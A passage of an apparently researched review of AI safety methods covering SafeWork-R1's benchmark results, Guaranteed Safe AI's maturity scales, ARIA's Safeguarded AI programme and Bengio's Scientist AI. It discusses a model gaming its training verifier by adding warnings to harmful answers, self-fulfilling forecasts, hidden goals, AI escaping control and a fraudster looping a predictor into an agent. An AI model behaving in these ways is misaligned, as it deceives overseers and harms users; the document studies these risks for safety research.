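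About half of SafeWork-R1's total gain on the four benchmarks comes from SIUO. The XSTest result suggests that the model did not achieve its gains by refusing nearly everything.

Most of the improvement on multi-turn attacks was on those that put a request into a form that safety training didn't cover, such as an unusual code. The harmless rate on these attacks rose from 39.12 to 88.48 per cent. On attacks that set a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions, the rate rose from 82.13 to 92.00 per cent.

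The laboratory's headline figure is an average improvement of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks, but the report doesn't show the calculation. The four-benchmark average rose by 25.8 percentage points, or 40.7 per cent of its starting value. Averaging the percentage gains for each benchmark instead gives about 54 per cent, because the SIUO score more than doubled from a low start. Including the report's two benchmarks of values lowers that to about 48 per cent. So 46.54 per cent is plausible as a relative gain over some set of benchmarks, but readers can't check it. The appendix also mistakenly gives a 23.4-point gain on MSSBench for a smaller model whose scores, 51.7 and 65.1, differ by only 13.4 points.

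The laboratory reports an average capability gain of 13.45 per cent on seven general benchmarks. On five of them, which cover mathematics, science and exam questions, the average score rose from 61.2 to 68.9, and half of that gain came from a single test of olympiad problems. But the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, fell from 86.3 to 74.9. The laboratory describes this as "no significant drop", although the failure rate nearly doubled.

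The search results are easier to trust because the questions have known answers. Across four sets of questions, accuracy rose from 26 to 43 per cent, and the share of confident wrong answers fell from 43 to 8 per cent. SafeWork-R1's confidence matched its correctness 75 per cent of the time. A model with the same accuracy that called every answer uncertain would make no confident mistakes, but its confidence would match its correctness only 57 per cent of the time. SafeWork-R1's confidence therefore gives some indication of whether an answer is correct.

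### "Safety aha moments"

The laboratory also reports "safety aha moments", in which the model seems to notice a danger as it reasons. In one example, a user asks how to improve their balance on a snowboard and attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city. The model gives the advice, then warns that urban snowboarding is risky and says the user should check whether it is legal there.

To look for such moments inside the model, the researchers used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If *S* is the model's internal state and *Y* is a safe reference answer, their mutual information is

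I(S; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer and *H*(*Y* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once the internal state is known. If the two are unrelated, the result is zero.

GPT-4o answered a set of safety questions, and the safety verifier selected the safe answers as references. The researchers then measured the mutual information between SafeWork-R1's internal state at each step of its output and the reference answer, which shows how strongly the two are related. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the mutual information had sharp peaks, often at words such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal". Training for shorter reasoning made safety words more common at the peaks and "however" and "but" less common.

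The peaks are evidence that the model's internal state at those words is related to the content of a safe answer, but they don't show that the model uses this information to decide what to do. GPT-4o's safe answers probably contain many of the same words, so a model that is about to write a routine warning could produce a peak without having assessed the danger. The finding is an association, in terms of Pearl's rungs. To test for a causal role, researchers could alter the internal state at a peak and check whether this makes the answer less safe than a similar alteration elsewhere does.

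The laboratory calls these insights spontaneous, but training may well have rewarded warnings directly, since one of the safety verifier's categories is a safe answer with a warning. If so, the behaviour would be closer to R²AI's mimetic reflection, in which a model learns to reason about risk by imitating safe behaviour.

### Testing a model with its own training verifier

The safety verifier that supplied rewards during training also scored the attack tests. This is a problem because training may teach a model to satisfy the verifier in ways that don't make its answers safe.

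Suppose a base model gives 400 harmful answers to 1,000 attacks, and the verifier catches 320 of them. The measured harmless rate is 68 per cent and the true rate is 60 per cent. If training makes all 320 of those answers harmless, the measured rate rises to 100 per cent and the true rate to 92 per cent. The final score is too high, but the 32-point gain is real. Now suppose 100 of the 320 answers stay harmful but change into a form the verifier misses, for instance because the model adds a warning to the same instructions. The measured rate is still 100 per cent, but the true rate is 82 per cent, so the real gain is only 22 points. The verifier rewards both kinds of change equally, so its reward does not steer training towards answers that are actually harmless over those that only pass the check.

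The laboratory's researchers found signs of this problem when they read some of the attack conversations. SafeWork-R1 tended to include more warnings, and some of its answers contained harmful content that the verifier's scores did not fully reflect. The researchers acknowledge this limitation of the evaluation but don't say how often it happened or whether the warnings caused the low harm scores. The effect of the warnings would be worth testing by removing them and rescoring the same answers.

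Other results suggest that the model did become safer. GPT-4o scored the XSTest answers, and FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark of hostile questions about values, has its own scoring model. The share of completely harmless answers on FLAMES rose substantially, from 39.1 to 65.3 per cent. More than a third of the answers still fell short of that standard, so the 90.24 per cent from the attack tests shouldn't be taken as a general safety rate.

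The laboratory also recruited 243 people to talk to five models in random order, and kept 237 valid samples. It reports that SafeWork-R1 performed about as well as the leading models and better in some respects. Participants judged qualities such as how trustworthy the conversation seemed, and a fluent but mistaken model could also do well on these. The laboratory used language-analysis software to conclude that SafeWork-R1 never used deceptive strategies. Such software can classify wording, but it can't establish whether a model is misleading someone.

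Later studies used different evaluators. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) scored its safety-trained models with three evaluators, and the models consistently beat the alternatives on all three. *SaFeR-VLM* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini grade a model's reasoning and final answer separately, and gave credit only for the highest safety score combined with reasonable helpfulness. Different evaluators may still share a blind spot, but a model is less likely to have learned the particular weaknesses of an evaluator that wasn't used in its training.

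### Checks added while the model runs

Besides training SafeWork-R1, the laboratory built a system that guides the model as it writes. At each step the system compares four possible continuations, which separate models score for safety, values and knowledge. Another component weights these scores according to the question, so safety would get a high weight for a request about explosives. The system then chooses the continuation with the highest weighted score.

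On 1,000 of the laboratory's own safety prompts, this guidance raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. A verifier also assigned these scores, so they have the same weakness as the attack results. Even so, the gain suggests that a safeguard outside the main model can still improve safety considerably after the training.

In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, likewise argues that AI agents need external monitoring while they operate as well as alignment during training. Fangcun may have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but SafeWork-R1's results are consistent with it.

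### Whether the order of the stages matters

The laboratory did not report an ablation (a comparison that removes or changes one part of a procedure) of the order of the stages. It did compare training with and without the method for shortening reasoning, and the version trained with the method scored higher on safety and values. It also plotted safety against capability during training and called the result a 45° balance. But the angle depends on the units of the axes, and one training run can't show what a different order would have done.

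Versions built on other models provide a few clues. The averages in this table are for the same four safety benchmarks as before.

| Base model | Stages used | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All four | 63.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All four | 57.4 | 84.1 |
| InternVL3-78B | First two | 67.0 | 87.3 |

The InternVL version came within two points of the main model after only two stages, so the first two stages may produce most of the gain on these benchmarks. This is not a controlled comparison, because the InternVL version had a different base model and a higher starting score. A text-only version based on a DeepSeek model went through only the second and third stages, because its base model had already learned from examples of reasoning. Its share of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 21.8 to 0.5 per cent.

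To test directly whether the order of training matters, researchers could train several copies of one model with the same data and computing time, changing only the order. One copy could learn safety before general capability, and another could learn everything together from the start. The laboratory put capability first on the grounds that later training can erase safety, which is plausible. But this order also makes the model more capable before the new safety training begins, which fits poorly with the idea of building safety in from the start.

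### Since July 2025

In the laboratory's published results, SafeWork-R1 averaged 89.2 per cent on the four safety benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4.1 (84.1), Gemini 2.5 Pro (81.6) and Claude Opus 4 (75.3). The attack tests compared it with a different set of models, and one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did slightly better against single-turn attacks. Newer models have since replaced all the comparison models, so these mid-2025 results don't show how SafeWork-R1 would rank now.

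Recent scores from other tests can't settle that either. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent across the systems it tested. It warns against treating the difference from its previous version as evidence of safer models, because the systems, prompts, attacks and evaluators all changed. The same caution applies to comparing these figures with SafeWork-R1's.

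SafeWork-R1 appears to have no direct successor as of October 2026. The laboratory's Safin-1 models have a similar aim but use a different method. Its other releases that year included Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model described in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). At the launch of a research platform in July 2026, the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, still maintained that development and safety should advance together, according to TV Santiago's *Laboratorio chino lanza plataforma de IA enfocada en la investigación* (2026).

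There also appears to be no published independent test of SafeWork-R1. Shanghai AI Lab released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to use and modify it, so outside researchers could repeat the multi-turn attacks on both SafeWork-R1 and its base model and have people or an unrelated evaluator judge the answers.

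## Guaranteed Safe AI: separate scales for models, specifications and proofs

R²AI puts mathematical proof, which it calls "verifiable reflection", at the top of its ladder. But any proof that an AI system is safe relies on a description of the world and a definition of safety, and either can be poor even when the proof is flawless. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) rate the description, the definition and the proof separately. Their position paper describes a family of research programmes that aim to give AI systems a numerical safety guarantee, which they argue tests alone can't supply for dangerous systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

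### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose an electric heater warms a tank of water, and a small controller switches the heater on or off once a minute. The water must never exceed 60 degrees.

In the world model, the water warms by at most 2 degrees in a minute when the heater is on and doesn't warm when it's off, and the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 degree. It allows a range of outcomes instead of predicting a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this caution, especially when modelling people, whose behaviour is too complicated to predict exactly.

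The safety specification is "the water never exceeds 60 degrees". The verifier establishes how well the controller meets that specification in the world model. If the controller heats only when the thermometer reads 57 or less, the proof is short. At a reading of 57, the water is at most 58 degrees, and a minute of heating brings it to at most 60. At higher readings the heater stays off and the water doesn't warm. So water that starts at or below 60 degrees never exceeds 60.

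In general the result is a number. Let π be the system's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, let *m* be the world model, and let ψ be the specification. Then

ψ(π, m)

is a value between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody is hurt in a year. The verifier calculates or bounds this value, and the system qualifies if the result falls in an acceptable range, which Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society decide. For the water tank the value is 1.

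The definition does not specify how developers build the AI system. For example, a verifier could act as a guardrail for a neural network that nobody understands, allowing only the actions it can prove safe.

### The levels on each scale

Each scale is a maturity model that ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that developers must go through the levels in order, and they recommend investing in cheap tests and ambitious proofs at the same time. The examples in these tables apply the levels to the water tank.

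| World model | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explicit model | Assumptions about heating are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts temperatures, and nobody knows how |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, which people test against known theories | A program proposes explanations of heat loss, and engineers check that it takes the textbook one seriously |
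| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Heating engineers check every assumption |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Engineers derive the heating limit from physics |
| 5 | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world | The controller never sends "on" when the reading is above 57 |

The level 5 example needs no world model and is true in any world because it concerns only the controller's input and output. However, it doesn't cover the temperature of the water, and a guarantee about that would require a world model.

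| Specification | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No stated requirement |
| 1 | Human judges' intuitions | A panel decides whether the heater seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | "Keep the water at a safe temperature" |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | "The water never exceeds 60 degrees" |
| 4 | Formal logic with neural networks supplying some concepts | "Nobody is scalded", with a network recognising scalds |
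| 5 | Rules that AI assembles from parts that people have checked | A full set of plumbing safety rules |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A complete definition of harm to the residents |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The heater's effects on every human interest |

The verifier scale has eleven levels. Level 0 gives no quantitative assurance, level 1 relies on improvised tests, and level 2 uses a standard set of tests that allows comparison between systems. Level 3 generates random variations on a test. At level 4 an automated tool chooses new inputs based on the system's earlier responses, and at level 5 the tool also uses the system's internal states. Testing at level 6 would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and level 7 does the same but tries the inputs most likely to cause failures first.

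Dalrymple and colleagues set the minimum for a strong guarantee at level 8, where the tester can stop after a finite time and know how much remains uncovered. Level 9 provides a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure and includes proofs that the probability is zero. At level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read and check.

An approach can't qualify as Guaranteed Safe AI if it has no specification or if its assumptions about the world remain hidden. But its world model doesn't have to be near the top of the scale. Dalrymple and colleagues include a research programme of Bengio's that would learn a level 2 model.

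### A perfect proof about a faulty heater

The water heater's world model scores 3 if engineers have audited its assumptions. Its specification scores 3 and its verifier scores 10. Another assessor might rate the world model higher, because Dalrymple and colleagues say that models built by hand would reach level 4 or 5. But their description of level 4 requires a proof from physical laws, which measurements of how fast a tank warms don't provide.

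Now suppose the switch can jam in the "on" position. The controller sends "off", the heater keeps running, and the water boils. The proof is still correct, but it assumes that the heater always responds to the controller.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this problem. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe in reality for *n* steps with a probability of at least

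(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the guarantee is 87 per cent over a day, 36 per cent over a week and practically zero over a year. The real heater may do better, because a jammed switch does no harm if someone notices in time, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. For a 99 per cent guarantee over a year, the chance of a modelling error would have to be below about 1 in 52 million per minute.

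For the same reason, a single overall level would mislead. Two systems with level 3 specifications, for example, could each have levels that add up to 14. One has a level 10 proof based on a level 1 simulator that is wrong in one use out of ten, so its guarantee allows failure in up to 10 per cent of uses. The other has a level 8 verifier, which leaves a failure risk of up to 1 in 1,000, and a level 3 world model that is wrong in one use out of 1,000, so its guarantee allows failure in only about 0.2 per cent.

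A profile of three levels keeps this information. It also shows that the first team should work on the simulator, since their proof is already as good as it can be. SafeWork-R1, whose makers tested it with a trained classifier, would score roughly 0 for its world model, 2 for its specification and between 2 and 4 for its verifier. Its developers could make the classifier much more accurate without getting any closer to a guarantee about what happens after a user follows the model's advice.

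### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. They could rule out certain bugs in the code, but not a broken transistor in the computer running it, and they had no proof that the landing would succeed. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software.

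Biology is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI system to verify that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson thinks this would require simulating a virus inside a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic describes this as asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

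A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal also included narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but a list doesn't protect against new ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but more accurate. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with events as they happen and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge.

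They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model accurately. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous AI system only has to predict the world well enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

Steve Omohundro, who worked on the framework, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that physicists already know the laws behind everyday phenomena, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter doubted that the laws would help much, because in practice engineers rely on measurements rather than calculations from fundamental physics. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, because engineers can give a pump or a computer chip a small number of well-understood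 states, whereas nobody can redesign the human body to make it easier to model. Omohundro also described a narrower aim, protecting infrastructure such as software, hardware and cryptography against AI attacks, and Dickson's objections are much weaker against that aim.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify than a rule about water temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it. A measurable substitute for harm may track it well in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises for that measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

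They offer a definition of harm as a starting point. Each outcome has a utility, or value, between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility that represents what is normal. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a care robot fails to bring a patient's insulin, and the patient's utility falls to 0.2 when it could have been 0.8. The failure counts as harm if the default utility is 0.8, but not if the default is 0.1 because the patient had no help before the robot arrived. Someone has to choose the default, and no proof can show that they chose well.

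A commenter on Dickson's essay raised a further problem that applies even to pure software. Engineers can prove that a program resists attack by describing that program in detail. To prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, they would also need a description of the database and of every other system the program might contact.

Proponents reply that most other methods also require developers to define what they want. They are right, since a scoring model used in reinforcement learning is a definition of good behaviour that nobody can read, but sharing the weakness doesn't remove it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using rules that are stricter than necessary, and AI tools that find cases where two proposed specifications disagree. They also suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system, because engineers can define a collision formally even if they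 can't define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

### Whether proofs can keep up

Proofs have traditionally taken a lot of skilled work, even for small programs. For large AI models in complex environments, the computing time for a proof can grow exponentially, as He, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. Methods for such systems also tend to be too conservative, so they may fail to approve a safe system.

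Proponents hope that AI will do most of this work. They don't need to trust the AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code. A person then has to understand only the checker, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof.

Another option is to extract what a network has learned into a program and verify the program instead. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a proponent, describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote its learned method as a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. The speaker called this a toy example, and extracting everything a large language model has learned would be far more work.

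The best evidence for automated proof came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind announced that it had verified the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of formal mathematics to check the reasoning behind the protocol. They wrote another 5.3 million to show that the compiled program matched it, and flagged 1 per cent of the code for human review. The work took four weeks. Earlier proofs of small but important programs took years, and one for a compiler took six.

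Researchers also put two old bugs back into a copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). This was a useful check that the system would not approve everything.

The project covered parts of the protocol, not the whole app. One of the researchers says in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption* that there is "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all software. The result weakens the objection that proofs are too laborious. But Signal's code is conventional software, written by people to do a defined job, so the result leaves open whether anyone can prove much about a large neural network.

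### ARIA changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2024. Its goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents. ARIA wanted the kind of guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

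The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to use those tools, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine application projects. One would check AI systems that manage business processes. The other would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid, where operators had not adopted the AI methods involved because the methods lacked safety guarantees.

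In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had reserved £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected. Many of the abilities the programme had planned to develop would probably arrive anyway, so ARIA moved the money into the tools. It later dropped the second round of funding for applications such as power grids, though existing projects could finish.

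Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out a new plan in May 2026. She wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for this work, with about £2.5–3.5 million for each of three to six teams to build products. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

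The applications have produced only early results. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one team, led by the company HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. In *Funded projects*, ARIA says the programme's success depends on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. ARIA doesn't appear to have reported such a demonstration yet.

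The change of plan is partly good news for formal verification, because it came as AI got better at writing proofs. But cybersecurity is also the area where world models are easiest to build. Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, trust will depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully. Critics consider these the hardest parts.

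### Probabilistic guarantees for robots

Robots and self-driving cars can't avoid the physical world. He and colleagues argue that for complex machines of this kind, proving safety in every situation is impractical, and developers should instead prove that the risk is below a chosen limit. If *f*(*x*) is 1 when situation *x* leads to a failure and 0 otherwise, an absolute guarantee requires *f*(*x*) = 0 for every *x*. A probabilistic one requires

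E[f(x)] < θ,

where the left side is the average failure rate over the situations the machine will meet, and θ is the limit. Developers would then keep improving the machine and lowering θ.

This fits within the earlier framework, since Dalrymple and colleagues already accept a reliable limit on the probability of failure as level 9. The difference is mostly in method, as they want to rely more on statistical sampling and less on the cautious models of traditional verification.

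Whether sampling is practical depends on the maximum failure rate allowed. If a machine completes *n* independent trials without failing, developers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. He and colleagues cite a limit of 1 failure per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects, which would take about 30,000 flawless trials to verify. For aircraft they cite 1 per billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years of nonstop flying by a thousand aircraft.

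For very safe machines, then, much of the evidence has to come from simulation, and the simulator is a world model. He and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can seriously underestimate risk. Real conditions also change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, which would undermine earlier safety figures.

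Researchers are therefore looking for ways to verify world models that machines learn from experience. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), Delgrange proposes an agent with a verifier that reports how safe the agent's plan is and how reliable the model behind it is. In one example, a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because it has too little data about it. This is a research proposal, and Delgrange says current methods either don't scale or need an accurate model from the start.

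High average accuracy wouldn't solve the robot's problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that planning can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly labels one dangerous route in 1,000 as safe, and a planner compares 1,000 dangerous routes. If the errors are independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that the model labels at least one of them safe. If that route is the shortest, the planner will choose it.

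### Levels reached by late 2026

The highest levels so far are in computer hardware and software. In *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025), lowRISC reports a proof about a small processor designed to prevent many common security flaws. The proof shows that, for any sequence of instructions, the processor design performs the same memory operations as the official specification. lowRISC still advises against relying on any single method and continues to use conventional tests.

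The ratings below are approximate. They come from comparing published descriptions with the three scales, not from the developers.

| Domain | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHERIoT-Ibex processor design | Close to 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Signal's encryption code | 3 or 4 | About 5 | 9 |
| Robots and cars in open surroundings | 1 to 3 | Usually 3 | Mostly below 8 |
| General-purpose chatbots and agents | Usually 0 | 1 or 2 | Mostly 1 to 5 |

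Engineers defined nearly everything that matters in the first two domains, including what each processor instruction does, but a chatbot's surroundings include its users, whom no one designed. Even the proof of Signal's encryption doesn't cover someone reading a message over the recipient's shoulder, because that person isn't in the world model.

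## Scientist AI and modular guardrails: what building safety in can mean

Besides using proof, developers can build safety into a system by leaving out whatever would make it dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving out goals. Its design, Scientist AI, would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. A year later, a group of robotics researchers argued almost the opposite, that developers should not rely on safety inside a model and that robots need a separate safety layer that engineers can test and replace on its own.

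### Intelligence without goals

Bengio and colleagues use "agency" to mean the combination of intelligence, the ability to act, and goals. Like R²AI's designers, they consider this combination the most dangerous. They call the actions open to a system its affordances. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, may be very intelligent but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing.

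According to the Scientist AI proposal, an AI system needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world to escape human control, so removing any one of them would prevent most such accidents. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only output probabilities. The design restricts both goals and actions because agency comes in degrees, and either restriction might be incomplete.

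Scientist AI has two components. A world model proposes theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Each theory gets a weight proportional to

P(data | theory) × 2^(−b),

where *b* is the length of the theory in bits. A theory that takes three more bits to state than its rival must fit the data eight times better to earn the same weight. The result depends partly on the language in which the theories are written, and how to choose that language is still an open question.

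The inference machine averages over the theories instead of using only the one with the most weight. Suppose a hospital asks whether a new drug will injure a patient. A theory with 90 per cent of the weight puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, and another with 10 per cent of the weight puts it at 30 per cent. The weighted average is about 3.1 per cent. A system that used only the leading theory would report about a thirtieth of that risk, and Bengio and colleagues want to avoid that kind of confident mistake.

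They also expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct solution that a larger network can approach more closely. They expect the reverse for today's agents, since a more capable agent is better at exploiting loopholes in its instructions. However, the correct solution is only the set of probabilities that the data support, so extra computing power won't reveal a danger if the data contain no sign of it.

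### Training on who said what

A model trained to continue human text may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one trained on human ratings may learn to tell people what they like to hear. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers could avoid both problems when training the Predictor, the part of Scientist AI that gives the probabilities.

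The first step is to rewrite the training data so that it distinguishes claims from facts. If a contractor's website says that a bridge is safe, the data would record that the contractor made this claim on a certain date. "The bridge is safe" becomes a separate statement, whose truth nobody has observed. The Predictor has to treat that statement as one possible explanation of the claim, along with others, such as the contractor wanting the final payment. Users can then ask whether the bridge is safe and get an estimate of how likely that is, whereas an ordinary language model might tell them what a contractor would say.

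The second step is "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, can cause a run on the bank and come true. If developers scored such forecasts by later events, training could favour alarming predictions that fulfil themselves. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past records. It could still forecast the effects of its own forecasts, but training would not reward it for causing them.

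This rule also covers how developers choose between versions of the Predictor. They couldn't choose a version because its predictions had led to the best results in use, since repeated choices of that kind would favour influence over accuracy. Companies would find this hard to follow because they normally keep the version their customers prefer.

### What the safety theorem covers

Training never reaches the ideal solution, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous Predictor along the way. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind a guardrail, raises the risk of a specified harm by more than a set limit. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of untrained ones with similar scores on the training objective. Let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that share. Then

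P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the limit is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is simple algebra once *C* is granted, and that nobody can calculate either number directly.

They expect *R* to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many coordinated errors. Suppose the Predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and that severely harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

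Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only for scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is reassuring almost entirely because it does assume independence, and one network's errors in similar conversations are likely to be related. If one Predictor in 1,000 has a general blind spot for slow manipulation, it may make all 10,000 errors together, and the share is then about 1 in 1,000. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, although finding none wouldn't prove it.

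The 2026 case for the Predictor is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the training data must achieve, but they don't provide a complete algorithm for it and leave empirical validation to later work. In a quicker option from the 2025 plan, developers would fine-tune an existing leading model to think up ways a request could go wrong, and use it as a guardrail while work on the full design continues.

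### A predictor that supervises an agent

A Predictor only answers questions, but many tasks require action. Bengio and colleagues would put planning and acting in separate software, called the scaffold, whose rules people can inspect. In Lu and Bengio's example, the scaffold proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Fixed safety rules then determine whether the installation goes ahead.

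In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the probability of harm, *p*, if the system releases an output with the probability if it doesn't. It blocks the output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a threshold amount. Raising a risk from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.70 to the log-odds, and raising it from 1 in a million to 2 in a million adds 0.69. The guardrail therefore treats the two increases almost alike, unless the tiny risks fall below a floor set by the designers.

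Small increases can also build up. With a threshold of 0.1, fifty outputs that each add 0.09 would all pass. If the increases add together, they multiply the odds of harm by 90, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes nearly 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a budget for the total risk. They also assume that withholding an output is the safe choice, which isn't always true. A guardrail that blocks a car's steering command on a motorway has to replace it with a safe one.

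An assessor rating the agent would record the Predictor as an external guardrail, while an assessor rating the Predictor itself would record it as safe by design. The same component would therefore appear at both ends of a maturity scale that runs from external to intrinsic safety.

### How goals could come back

Training might produce a network with goals of its own even though nobody rewarded them. Bengio and colleagues argue that a goal can do serious damage only if it distorts many predictions about harm, and that such distortions would lower the network's training score. This is a good answer for broad distortions, but a distortion confined to a few crucial questions would lower the score only slightly, so they require training to give safety questions a minimum weight.

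They also hope that hidden goals would show up in the Predictor's explanations. The Predictor can support an answer with a chain of plain statements, each with its own probability, and training penalizes chains whose probabilities are inconsistent. But they concede that a network may contain beliefs that never appear in its statements. Researchers call the problem of uncovering such beliefs "eliciting latent knowledge", and Scientist AI solves only part of it.

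A more immediate doubt is that users can supply the missing goals. Suppose a fraudster asks which of ten emails is most likely to persuade an accountant to transfer money, sends the best one, enters the accountant's reply and asks again. The Predictor answers every question honestly, but together with the fraudster it forms a system that pursues a goal. A short program could run the same loop thousands of times. Of the three parts of agency, the Predictor would provide intelligence, and the program would add goals and affordances.

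Bengio and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025. They proposed using a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse questions or answers that carry too much risk, and they also called for secure storage, laws and international treaties. A system without goals would therefore still need guardrails against its users. Many customers would probably want to build this loop for ordinary commercial reasons, since companies compete to sell agents.

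### A separate layer for robots

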